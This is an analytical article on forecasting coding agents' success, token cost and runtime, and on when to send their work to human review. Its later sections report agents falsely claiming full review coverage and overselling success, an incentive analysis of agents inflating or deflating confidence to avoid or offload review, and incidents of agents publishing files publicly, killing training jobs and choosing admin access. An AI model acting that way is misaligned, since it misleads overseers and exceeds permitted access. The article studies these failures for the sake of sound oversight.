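GPT-5, a model from August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Assume for simplicity that β is 1. The forecast for a 30-minute task is then 137/(137 + 30) = 82%, and for an eight-hour task it is 137/(137 + 480) = 22%. With a gentler slope of 0.66, the forecasts would be 73% and 30%. METR also publishes the task length at which each agent should succeed 80% of the time, h₈₀, and the two horizons determine the slope:

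β = ln 4 / ln(h/h₈₀)

To use the curve, someone has to estimate how long the new task would take a person. An error in that estimate changes the forecast only moderately. With a slope of 1, overestimating a 137-minute task by a factor of two lowers the forecast from 50% to 33%. METR timed people who were new to each task, so if a developer could fix a bug in her own project in 30 minutes, the right time to enter is probably longer.

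A bigger weakness is that the curve gives the same forecast to every task of the same length. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The curve's forecasts for these tasks all lie between about 43% and 60%, so within this group its AUROC is close to 0.5 and its Brier score is close to 0.25. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a forecaster who knew its success rate on each task would have an AUROC of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.08.

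The agents Kaddour and colleagues tested supplied little of this missing knowledge, though an agent that has read the code could in principle supply some of it.

The curve is also least reliable for the longest jobs. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work.

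### Which tasks count as similar?

An agent's chance of success can depend more on the kind of work than on its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models.

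Doubling a job's length lowered the success rate by 11 points, while the success rates for the two kinds of work differed by 54 points. Some of that gap may come from length, if monitoring jobs tend to be shorter.

Suppose a manager wants to delegate three hours of work on serving code. A forecast based on tasks of similar length gives a 46% chance of success, and one based on tasks of the same kind gives 25%. If 25% is correct, forecasting 46% adds (0.46 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.04 to the expected Brier score. For a three-hour monitoring job with a true success rate of 79%, forecasting 46% adds 0.11.

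The manager could use only past tasks that match in both length and kind, but there may be so few of them that the estimate is as misleading as one from a broader group. With 20 such tasks and a success rate of 25%, for example, the margin of error is about 19 points either way.

Records also go out of date quickly. In March, OpenAI's agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Anyone still using those figures in October would have underestimated the success rates by more than 20 points. The slope β also fell, from 1 in March to about 0.66 in October, which means that doubling a task's length reduced the odds of success by 37% instead of 50%.

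The rate also depends on whether successes with human help count. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in earlier OpenAI data, covering January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate for those tasks by more than half, and a manager who plans to leave the agent alone needs the lower figure.

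### Predicting cost from the run itself

A record of past tasks can't show that the current run is going badly, but a statistical model that watches the run might. Ouyang and colleagues designed TokenCast to forecast token use this way, without asking a language model for an estimate. It describes any stretch of consecutive steps with three numbers:

- n, the number of steps
- g, the number of tokens by which the input grew
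- b = C − nL, where C is the total number of tokens used and L is the input length at the start of the stretch

When stretch B follows stretch A, their steps simply add up, and so does the growth of the input. The combined b needs an extra term:

b = b_A + b_B + n_B × g_A

The last term is the cost of re-reading, since every step in B reads the text that A added.

The 20-step run from earlier starts with 10,000 input tokens and adds 2,000 per step. The first ten steps use 190,000 input tokens, so b is 190,000 − 10 × 10,000 = 90,000. The last ten use 390,000 but start from 30,000, so b is 390,000 − 10 × 30,000 = 90,000 again. Both halves therefore have the description (10, 20,000, 90,000), although the second uses about twice as many input tokens. For the whole run, b is 90,000 + 90,000 + 10 × 20,000 = 380,000, and adding 20 × 10,000 gives the correct total of 580,000.

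This description lets the model recognize similar work wherever it occurs in a run. When Ouyang and colleagues left out the growth term, the average error rose by about 10%.

TokenCast uses decision trees trained on completed runs. Before a run, it has little more than the task's text and settings. After each step, it also has the number of tokens used so far, any test results and tool errors, and the number of steps since the agent last made progress. It forecasts the remaining tokens both directly and by combining forecasts for stretches of the run, then merges the two results with another model. It adds the tokens already used to update its forecast of the total.

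In one run, GPT-5.4 was repairing a bug in xarray, a Python library for labeled data. TokenCast's first forecast was 195,000 tokens. At step 14, the agent's check crashed on a feature that another library had removed, and the forecast rose to 282,000. One step later, the agent had worked around the problem and its checks passed, and the forecast fell to 252,000. The run used 243,000 tokens, including 92,000 after the checks had passed, while the agent reviewed its changes and prepared its submission.

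### Where TokenCast beats the agent

Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs, in which six models worked on 240 tasks in two harnesses. The tasks included bug fixes, questions that required searches, knowledge questions and questions about long documents. The researchers tested TokenCast only on tasks that weren't in its training data. For self-forecasts, they extended Bai and colleagues' method so that the agent also gave estimates during the run.

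The table shows the average error on SWE-bench Verified, in thousands of tokens. "Median" is the error from always predicting the median token count of the same model's past runs.

| | Before the run: agent | TokenCast | Median | During the run: agent | TokenCast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 152 | 144 | 179 | 126 | 80 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 139 | 151 | 171 | 122 | 89 | 133 |
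| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 164 | 158 | 193 | 132 | 70 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 195 | 213 | 232 | 158 | 106 | 177 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 221 | 192 | 284 | 173 | 124 | 198 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 265 | 272 | 302 | 214 | 152 | 218 |

Before the run, neither TokenCast nor the agent itself was clearly the better forecaster. TokenCast was more accurate in 11 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, drawn from four benchmarks, and its error was about 1% larger on average. Once the agent had completed some steps, TokenCast was more accurate in all 24, with an average error about 35% smaller. Ouyang and colleagues report more modest figures because they compare TokenCast with the best of four other methods in each case. On that comparison, it was 2.2% worse before the run and 27.8% better during it.

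The agents forecast poorly during the run. GPT-5.4's forecasts of its remaining tokens beat the median in the table by only 3%, even though that median is a single number that ignores how much work the agent has already done. Before the run, GPT-5.4 had beaten the median by 15%. The agent apparently made little use of the evidence its own work produced, whereas TokenCast used it well.

Some of that evidence came from the agent's own planning. After the agent completed a step, the number of items left on its to-do list was one of TokenCast's most useful inputs. An agent's plan can help predict how many tokens it will use even when its own estimate doesn't.

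TokenCast's 90% ranges were also more reliable. Those made before the run contained the true total 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agent's. TokenCast's ranges were about twice as wide, but they still did better on a score that adds 20 times the size of any miss to the width of the range. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Ouyang and colleagues had used separate tasks to widen TokenCast's ranges but not the agent's. Widening the agent's ranges in the same way would have improved their coverage too.

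TokenCast is also much faster than asking the agent after every step, taking a total of 33 milliseconds per run to update its forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 runs under seven token budgets and stopped any run forecast to exceed its budget. With TokenCast's forecasts, this method used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than letting every run continue until it finished or hit the limit, and just as many runs finished. With the agent's own forecasts, it used an average of 300,000 tokens per run, compared with 215,000 for the simple limit, because the forecasts alone used 166,000. The replay didn't check whether the finished runs had solved their tasks.

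TokenCast forecasts cost, so it doesn't show whether an outside predictor can also recognize a run that will fail. Hathidara's formula, based on step number and output length, often beat his trained agent, which is a hint that even a simple outside predictor can.

### Estimating runtime from outside

An outside predictor of runtime can use the agent's speed, which the agent itself usually doesn't know. *AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026) aims to run agents when electricity is cleanest without missing the user's deadline. A small language model on the user's computer splits the task into phases and estimates the time for each. It starts from typical figures in earlier research, such as 14.71 steps for work on a code repository and 267.6 tokens per step. If GPT-5.4 writes 74 tokens per second, the writing would take about 53 seconds, before any adjustment for difficulty, tools or retries.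 The estimator then revises the remaining time as the agent works.

The estimates were too long for all six workloads, with proportionally larger errors on the shorter ones. Yan and colleagues don't state an average error, so we can't tell whether their estimator is more accurate than the agents' own forecasts, which were also usually too long. The long estimates were still good enough for their purpose, since every workload finished before its deadline and the carbon savings were close to those from knowing the exact runtime.

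### Reading the model's activations

A model may have information about its chances that it doesn't express when asked. As it reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. A probe is a small predictor trained on those numbers. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used linear probes, which multiply each activation a_i by a learned weight w_i and turn the sum into a probability:

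P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ w_i a_i))

The probe reads the activations after the question and before the model writes anything. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on questions that open models had already attempted, so they knew which ones each model could answer. The questions covered mathematics and short programming problems, and involved no long runs or tools. The table gives the mathematics results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, taking the most common of its five answers to each question. The last column is for a predictor that uses only the words in the question.

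| Reasoning effort | Success rate | AUROC: linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe always beat the words alone, so the activations contained information beyond the question's topic. But the probe became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer. One likely reason is that longer reasoning leaves more of the outcome undecided at the time of the probe's prediction. This problem should be much worse in long agent runs, where success may depend on files and test results that the agent hasn't seen yet. The nonlinear probe recovered much of the lost accuracy at high effort, but not at medium effort. On programming problems, the linear probe's AUROC for the same model was between 0.67 and 0.71.

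The activations also represented how hard humans found a question more clearly than how hard the model found it. On questions from a school mathematics competition, probes predicted the difficulty for students with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87. For the model's own success rate, the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64, and it fell as reasoning effort rose. Similarly, agents seem to start from human working times when they estimate their own. Even so, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty ratings did.

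Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each question to the model with the best balance of expected success and cost. On one mathematics benchmark, this routing matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and cost about 70% less. They didn't ask the models to state their confidence, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe beats a self-forecast.

A small test on real agent runs is less encouraging. Two of the rival methods in Ouyang and colleagues' comparison predict token use from a model's activations, and for Qwen3.8 and Llama the researchers could read the agent's own activations. On Qwen3.8's SWE-bench Verified runs, the two methods had average errors of 171,000 and 176,000 tokens. The agent's own forecasts did about as well, with an average error of 173,000, and TokenCast did much better, at 124,000. But other researchers had designed both methods to predict the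 length of a single reply, and the methods received only a short excerpt of each run, so a probe built for agents might do better.

Probes might also help explain failed runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trains linear probes to find the step at which a run went wrong. Language models often get this wrong when asked directly. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the right step in 51% of cases on one set of failed runs and 25% on another. Finding this step is easier than forecasting in one respect, because the run is already known to have failed. A live warning system would also have to avoid raising too many false alarms on successful runs.

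### When the model or harness changes

An outside predictor learns from past runs, which may become a poor guide when the user switches to a new model, harness or type of task. Ouyang and colleagues tested all three changes. When they trained TokenCast on runs from the harness it would be used with, its forecasts on new tasks had 17% less error than the median before the run and 25% less during it. When they trained it on runs of the same models in the other harness, its error was 4% more than the median's before the run and only 4% less during it.

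New types of task were a bigger problem for TokenCast. On a separate set of public runs, its error during the run was 47% larger than the agent's own when TokenCast had seen no tasks from the new domain. With ten example tasks, its error was 9% smaller than the agent's, and with twenty it was 15% smaller.

Errors caused by switching to a new model were harder to fix. Even with up to twenty tasks from the new model, TokenCast's forecasts of the remaining output tokens were slightly worse than the median. But TokenCast did well without retraining when the researchers turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning. Its average error during the run was 82,000 tokens, compared with 121,000 for the agent's forecasts.

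METR's curves also need new data for each model. An evaluation involves about a thousand runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR doesn't evaluate every model, and in May 2026 it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A company can instead keep its own record of successes and failures, but it has to check enough results to get a useful success rate.

Probes are tied most closely to one model, because a probe's weights are fitted to that model's activations. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code. Using a probe also requires access to the activations, which customers of closed models normally don't have, though the company that runs the model could offer the probe's forecast as part of its service.

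An agent's own forecast needs none of this preparation. It may be the best available forecast of cost on the first day with a new kind of task, though an outside predictor could become more accurate after only ten completed tasks.

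## When should a forecast bring in a human?

Someone has to decide how low the predicted chance of success must be to justify a person's time, whether the forecast comes from the agent or from an outside predictor. Escalation means stopping or pausing a run so that a person can decide what happens next. Reviewing finished work before anyone uses it serves the same purpose.

Let p be the chance that the agent's work is correct, L the cost of a failure that nobody notices, h the cost of a review, and d the share of failures that the review catches. Someone has to redo failed work either way, so L should include only the extra cost of not noticing. Without a review, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. With one, it is h + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. The review pays for itself when the first is larger than the second, which simplifies to

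(1 − p) × d × L > h, or p < 1 − h/(dL)

If an unnoticed failure costs $500, a review costs $150 and the reviewer catches every failure, a review is worth buying when the chance of success is below 1 − 150/500 = 0.7, or 70%. At a 60% chance of success, the expected loss without a review is $200, which is more than the review costs. At 80%, the expected loss is $100, which is less. If the reviewer catches only half of the failures, the cutoff drops to 40%, and if the reviewer catches 30% or fewer, a review is never worth its cost.

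DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this cutoff has a lower expected loss than any other when d = 1 and the forecasts are calibrated. They also show that a constant bias in the forecasts has the same effect as moving the cutoff. For example, an agent that overstates its chances by 20 percentage points and escalates when its forecast is below 0.7 escalates only when its true chance is below 0.5.

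### A hundred repairs

The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected from reviewers of finished patches show how much this matters. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of its tasks, so it would fail 65 out of 100. Across all three models, reviewers gave 72% of failed patches a forecast of 0.7 or higher in the ordinary review, and 45% in the bug-finding review. The table applies those shares to the 65 failures, using the costs above and assuming a person reviews every patch rated below 0.7.

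| | Failures that pass unreviewed | Cost of those failures | Cost of human reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 65 | $32,500 | $0 | $32,500 |
| Follow the ordinary forecasts | 47 | $23,500 | at least $2,700 | at least $26,200 |
| Follow the bug-finding forecasts | 29 | $14,500 | at least $5,400 | at least $19,900 |
| Review everything | 0 | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 0 | $0 | $9,750 | $9,750 |

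The totals for the two sets of forecasts are minimums because the person would also review any correct patches rated below 0.7, which could add as much as $5,250.

Following either set of forecasts costs less than reviewing nothing but more than reviewing everything. Skipping a review saves $150 if the patch is correct and loses $350 if it isn't, so skipping saves money overall only when more than 70% of the skipped patches are correct. Even if all 35 correct patches were rated 0.7 or higher, they would make up only 43% of the 82 patches skipped under ordinary review and 55% of the 64 skipped under bug-finding review.

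A higher cutoff wouldn't necessarily help. GPT's forecasts based on finished patches were 38 percentage points too high on average. If every forecast were too high by that amount, a stated 100% would mean a 62% chance of success, still below 70%. Recalibrating the forecasts would put nearly all of them close to 35%, and the person would again review everything.

The example is only illustrative, because the dollar amounts are invented and the 72% and 45% are averages over three models rather than GPT's own figures. A higher review price can reverse the result. At $300 per review, reviewing everything costs $30,000, while following the bug-finding forecasts with the same cutoff costs $25,300 plus $300 for each correct patch sent to review. Following the forecasts is then cheaper if they send no more than 15 correct patches to review. The answer also changes if the agent is more reliable. With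 10 failures in 100 tasks and the original prices, reviewing nothing costs $5,000 and reviewing everything costs $15,000. A forecast would then be useful if it could identify a group of patches in which more than 30% were wrong.

### Do models weigh these costs themselves?

An agent that decides for itself when to escalate has a cutoff, even if nobody chose it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this cutoff in eight models. Each model predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or whether readers had judged a comment toxic. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind. The model then chose between acting on its prediction and passing the case to a person.

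GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. On the fitted trend, two other models would escalate more than half of their cases even at 100% accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted the accuracy at which it escalated half of its cases. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore send its staff far more or far fewer cases, even if nothing else in the system changes.

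Telling models how bad a wrong answer is compared with escalating helped most when they also reasoned for longer. The researchers told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 65% of cases without this information, 76% with it, and 87% when it also reasoned for longer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 62%, 64% and 79%.

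Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation made its choices almost perfect, even on a kind of decision not in the training data. But when the researchers removed the stated accuracy, p, from the prompt, the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate p, which nobody can supply to an agent halfway through a repair.

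### How much does the reviewer catch?

The worked example assumed a reviewer who notices every failure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which 1,053 hired testers had to approve or reject an agent's commands. Partway through, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

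If d is 0.136 and L is $500, a review saves at most $68, even when failure is certain, so a $150 review would never be worthwhile. If clicking "approve" costs $1, the cutoff would be about 0.985, which would favor asking about nearly everything if d stayed the same. But the test suggests that frequent questions lower d by making people less attentive, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, so an overly cautious agent can make its own warnings less useful.

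People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. The difference could also arise because a plan contains more to disagree with. The testers weren't working on their own code and might have been more careful if they had been. Anthropic also used these results to support a change to its product.

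The way an agent presents its work can help the reviewer. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) tested written agreements about what a coding agent may do and what evidence it must return. Reviewers who didn't know which runs had used an agreement rated the evidence from runs with an agreement as more sufficient in 22 of 30 comparisons and less sufficient in none. The code was no more likely to be correct. Better evidence could make a review quicker or more thorough, and either would raise the cutoff.

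*Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who had answered clarifying questions could feel better understood and become more willing to accept a recommendation that still had problems. An agent that asks the user for help at the start may therefore get a less critical review at the end.

### What can an alarm still save?

An alarm before a run can save the whole cost of the run, while an alarm during it can save only what the agent hasn't yet spent. Once the run is over, an alarm can only prevent someone from using a bad result. Suppose that a success is worth V and that finishing the run will cost another R_k. Ending the run saves money when

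p × V < R_k

The formula leaves out money already spent. If a repair is worth $500 and the whole run costs $10, starting is worthwhile unless the chance of success is below 2%. Halfway through, with $5 left to spend, continuing is worthwhile unless the chance is below 1%. Saving tokens is therefore a weak reason to end a cheap run. The case for stopping is stronger when the run is expensive, when someone is waiting for the result, or when the agent is about to do damage.

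Lin and colleagues used their recorded runs to test a policy of ending each run the first time the model's output was "impossible". Depending on the model, this saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The table shows the range across the five models in each environment.

| | Tokens saved in failed runs | False-abort rate |
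|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (bug fixes) | 7% to 51% | 0% |
| Warehouse (stock and cash management) | 42% to 91% | 3.9% to 14.8% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 11% to 48% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Search-R1 (questions needing searches) | 0% to 19% | 0% to 1.2% |

The false-abort rate is measured per forecast, not per run. One false alarm is enough to end a run, so the share of good runs lost can be much higher. GPT-5.2 gave 176 false alarms in the warehouse, a rate of 13.8%. Each run had at most 11 forecasts, so the alarms came from at least 16 of the 64 runs that could have met their targets. The policy would have ended at least a quarter of those runs.

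The published false-alarm rates also seem to include forecasts from failed runs in the denominator, which makes the rates look lower. There were no false alarms on SWE-bench, but Lin and colleagues sampled only 512 forecasts per model from the long coding runs. A live system that asked for a forecast after every step would have more chances to mistakenly stop a run that would have succeeded.

A few lost successes can outweigh the savings from ending runs early. Suppose 40 of 100 runs fail, each run costs $10, and a success is worth $500. Saving half of the tokens in the failed runs is worth $200, while losing three successes costs $1,500. Pausing the run and calling a person would be safer than ending it, because a false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary review instead of the loss of a finished repair. The savings also leave out the cost of the forecasts. In Ouyang and colleagues' replay,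 forecasts made by the agent itself cost more than they saved.

An agent sometimes has reason to wait before escalating, because a later forecast can draw on more evidence. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyzes this choice for a weaker model that can hand its work to a stronger one. In simulations, the best threshold for escalating differed from a threshold based only on the immediate choice, and poor calibration undermined the method. Waiting makes sense only if the forecasts improve during the run, and in the experiments described earlier they often did not.

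### When do deployed agents stop?

Agents in ordinary use already stop to consult people, though rarely because of an explicit forecast. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons, as classified by Claude.

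| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
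| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of the listed reasons for stopping concern something only the user could provide, such as a preference, a password or permission. None is that the agent expected to fail. A success forecast might drop in these situations, but the user couldn't tell from it what was missing.

Experienced users approved fewer steps in advance than new users but interrupted the agent more often. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic suggests that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.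 They may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more intervention anyway.

Independent data on how often the agent asks are less favorable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, and after about 46% of turns they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

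The two datasets have similar interruption rates, so they differ mainly in how often the agent stops. Baumann and colleagues were surprised by the difference and don't explain it. The developers in their dataset were early adopters working on public projects, and the two teams may have counted different kinds of stop. Neither dataset shows whether the agent stopped on the runs that would otherwise have failed. The high rate of corrections suggests that many problems become apparent only after the agent has finished a turn.

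### Agents that are allowed to ask

A controlled experiment can show which questions an agent should have asked. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. The agent could ask a simulated person for help. The simulated person answered questions about these details and told the agent that any other question was irrelevant.

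The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the details supplied and then with the option to ask. "Gaps found" is the share of missing details that the agent asked about.

| | Database: all details | Able to ask | Gaps found | Programming: all details | Able to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
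| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The benchmark is deliberately severe, since missing one detail is normally enough to fail a task. If an agent notices each gap 61% of the time, independently of the others, it will notice all four gaps in a task only about 14% of the time. Ordinary requests probably have fewer gaps that the agent can't fill by guessing. Still, the agents missed many gaps even though they had an easy way to ask, and often about half or more of the questions they did ask were irrelevant.

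Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could ask questions and look at the databases, but 11% when it could only ask questions. A person who invites questions only at the start would therefore miss most of the useful ones. Training can also improve how a model asks. After reinforcement learning that rewarded relevant questions and penalized irrelevant ones, a 32-billion-parameter model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including kinds of tasks it hadn't trained on.

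### One person, several agents

So far we have assumed that the cost of a review, h, is fixed, but a person who supervises several agents can answer only one at a time. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), nearly 29% of Codex users inside OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point in the period it covers. Most users outside the company ran few agents in parallel.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that share one person. Suppose the person is available half the time and two idle agents are waiting. Answering one delays the other by two periods on average. If each period of delay costs $50, the answer costs $100 on top of the person's time. In the earlier example, h would rise from $150 to $250 and the cutoff would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. The same forecast, such as 0.6, can therefore justify a review when no other agent is waiting but not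 when one is.

The best time to ask also depends on what else the agent could be doing. In one example, an agent lacks a detail that has an even chance of being in its records. If it has no other work, it should search the records first, but if it does, it should ask immediately and do that work while it waits. The person then has a 75% chance of having to answer, up from 50%. Asking more often is the better decision here, so asking few questions isn't a reliable sign of a good agent.

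In simulations, a policy that accounted for these delays cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask. In the model, the person always answers correctly and the system has the true probability that a search will succeed. The benefit would probably be smaller with the overconfident forecasts described in earlier sections.

### Certain to succeed at the wrong thing

The cutoff for p covers the risk that an agent won't finish the task. A separate risk is that it will finish an action that nobody wanted. An agent may correctly give itself a 99% chance of deleting a folder when the user needs the folder. Let q be the chance that an action is unwanted and H the damage it would do. Reviewing the action beforehand pays when

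q × d × H > h, or q > h/(dH)

If the damage would be $50,000, the review costs $150 and the reviewer always notices the problem, a 0.3% chance of damage is enough to justify the review. This rule doesn't use the agent's forecast of success. If the damage happens only when the action works, a more capable agent is more likely to cause it.

Anthropic describes three such actions that an automatic check stopped inside the company. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand containers and delete jobs that were training models on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, but the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The agent could have been right to expect each action to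 work.

Unwanted actions also occur outside coding and can be much less dramatic. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants asked an agent to buy toothpaste and didn't think to name a brand until they saw it choosing one. They also sometimes took control before the agent could make a mistake they couldn't undo.

An agent could ask a human before any action that can't be reversed, which doesn't require a success forecast. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so few calls would need approval. However, Claude classified the calls from limited context and couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

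The automatic check in Claude Code works similarly. A separate classifier examines each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people caught 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

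### When an agent gains from a high forecast

Using a forecast to decide who gets reviewed can give the agent a reason to change it. Suppose an agent in training loses the squared error of its forecast, as in the rewards described earlier, so that its best answer is its true chance of success, p. Now suppose it also receives a bonus B whenever its work goes through without review, which happens when its stated confidence is at least 0.7. If p is below 0.7, stating 0.7 instead lowers its expected accuracy reward by (0.7 − p)², so exaggerating pays when

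B > (0.7 − p)²

With a true chance of 50%, a bonus above 0.04 is enough. If an agent is penalized for failures but loses nothing by escalating, it can instead do best by understating its chances and passing difficult work to people. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone in either case, because training can reinforce whichever reports earn more reward.

Agents can give unreliable reports even when nobody pressures them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and describe how much they had covered, then compared each report with the log of what the agent had opened. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

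Even by that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. In just over half of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in about another quarter it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

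Smyth and colleagues point to research suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models favor the appearance of success. Their experiment can't show that this caused the false claims, since an agent may also lose track of which files it has read. False claims may be less common in everyday use. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an organization that studies AI behavior, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. That analysis covered all kinds of coding work, while Smyth and colleagues chose long reviews in which it is easy to skip something.

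The log in their experiment was useful because it didn't depend on the agent's account. Test results and records of tool calls can do the same in an escalation system, provided the agent can't alter them. Using a forecaster that gains nothing from the work being accepted would also remove the bonus in the formula above. However, a separate instance of the same model may still miss the same problems the agent does.

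Random checks also work, whether the forecasts are wrong by mistake or because of an incentive. In the example with 100 repairs, ordinary review let 82 patches through if all the correct ones were rated 0.7 or higher. Having a person check eight of those, chosen at random, would cost $1,200 and find four or five failures on average. If patches rated 0.7 or higher had at least a 70% chance of being correct, the average would be at most two or three.
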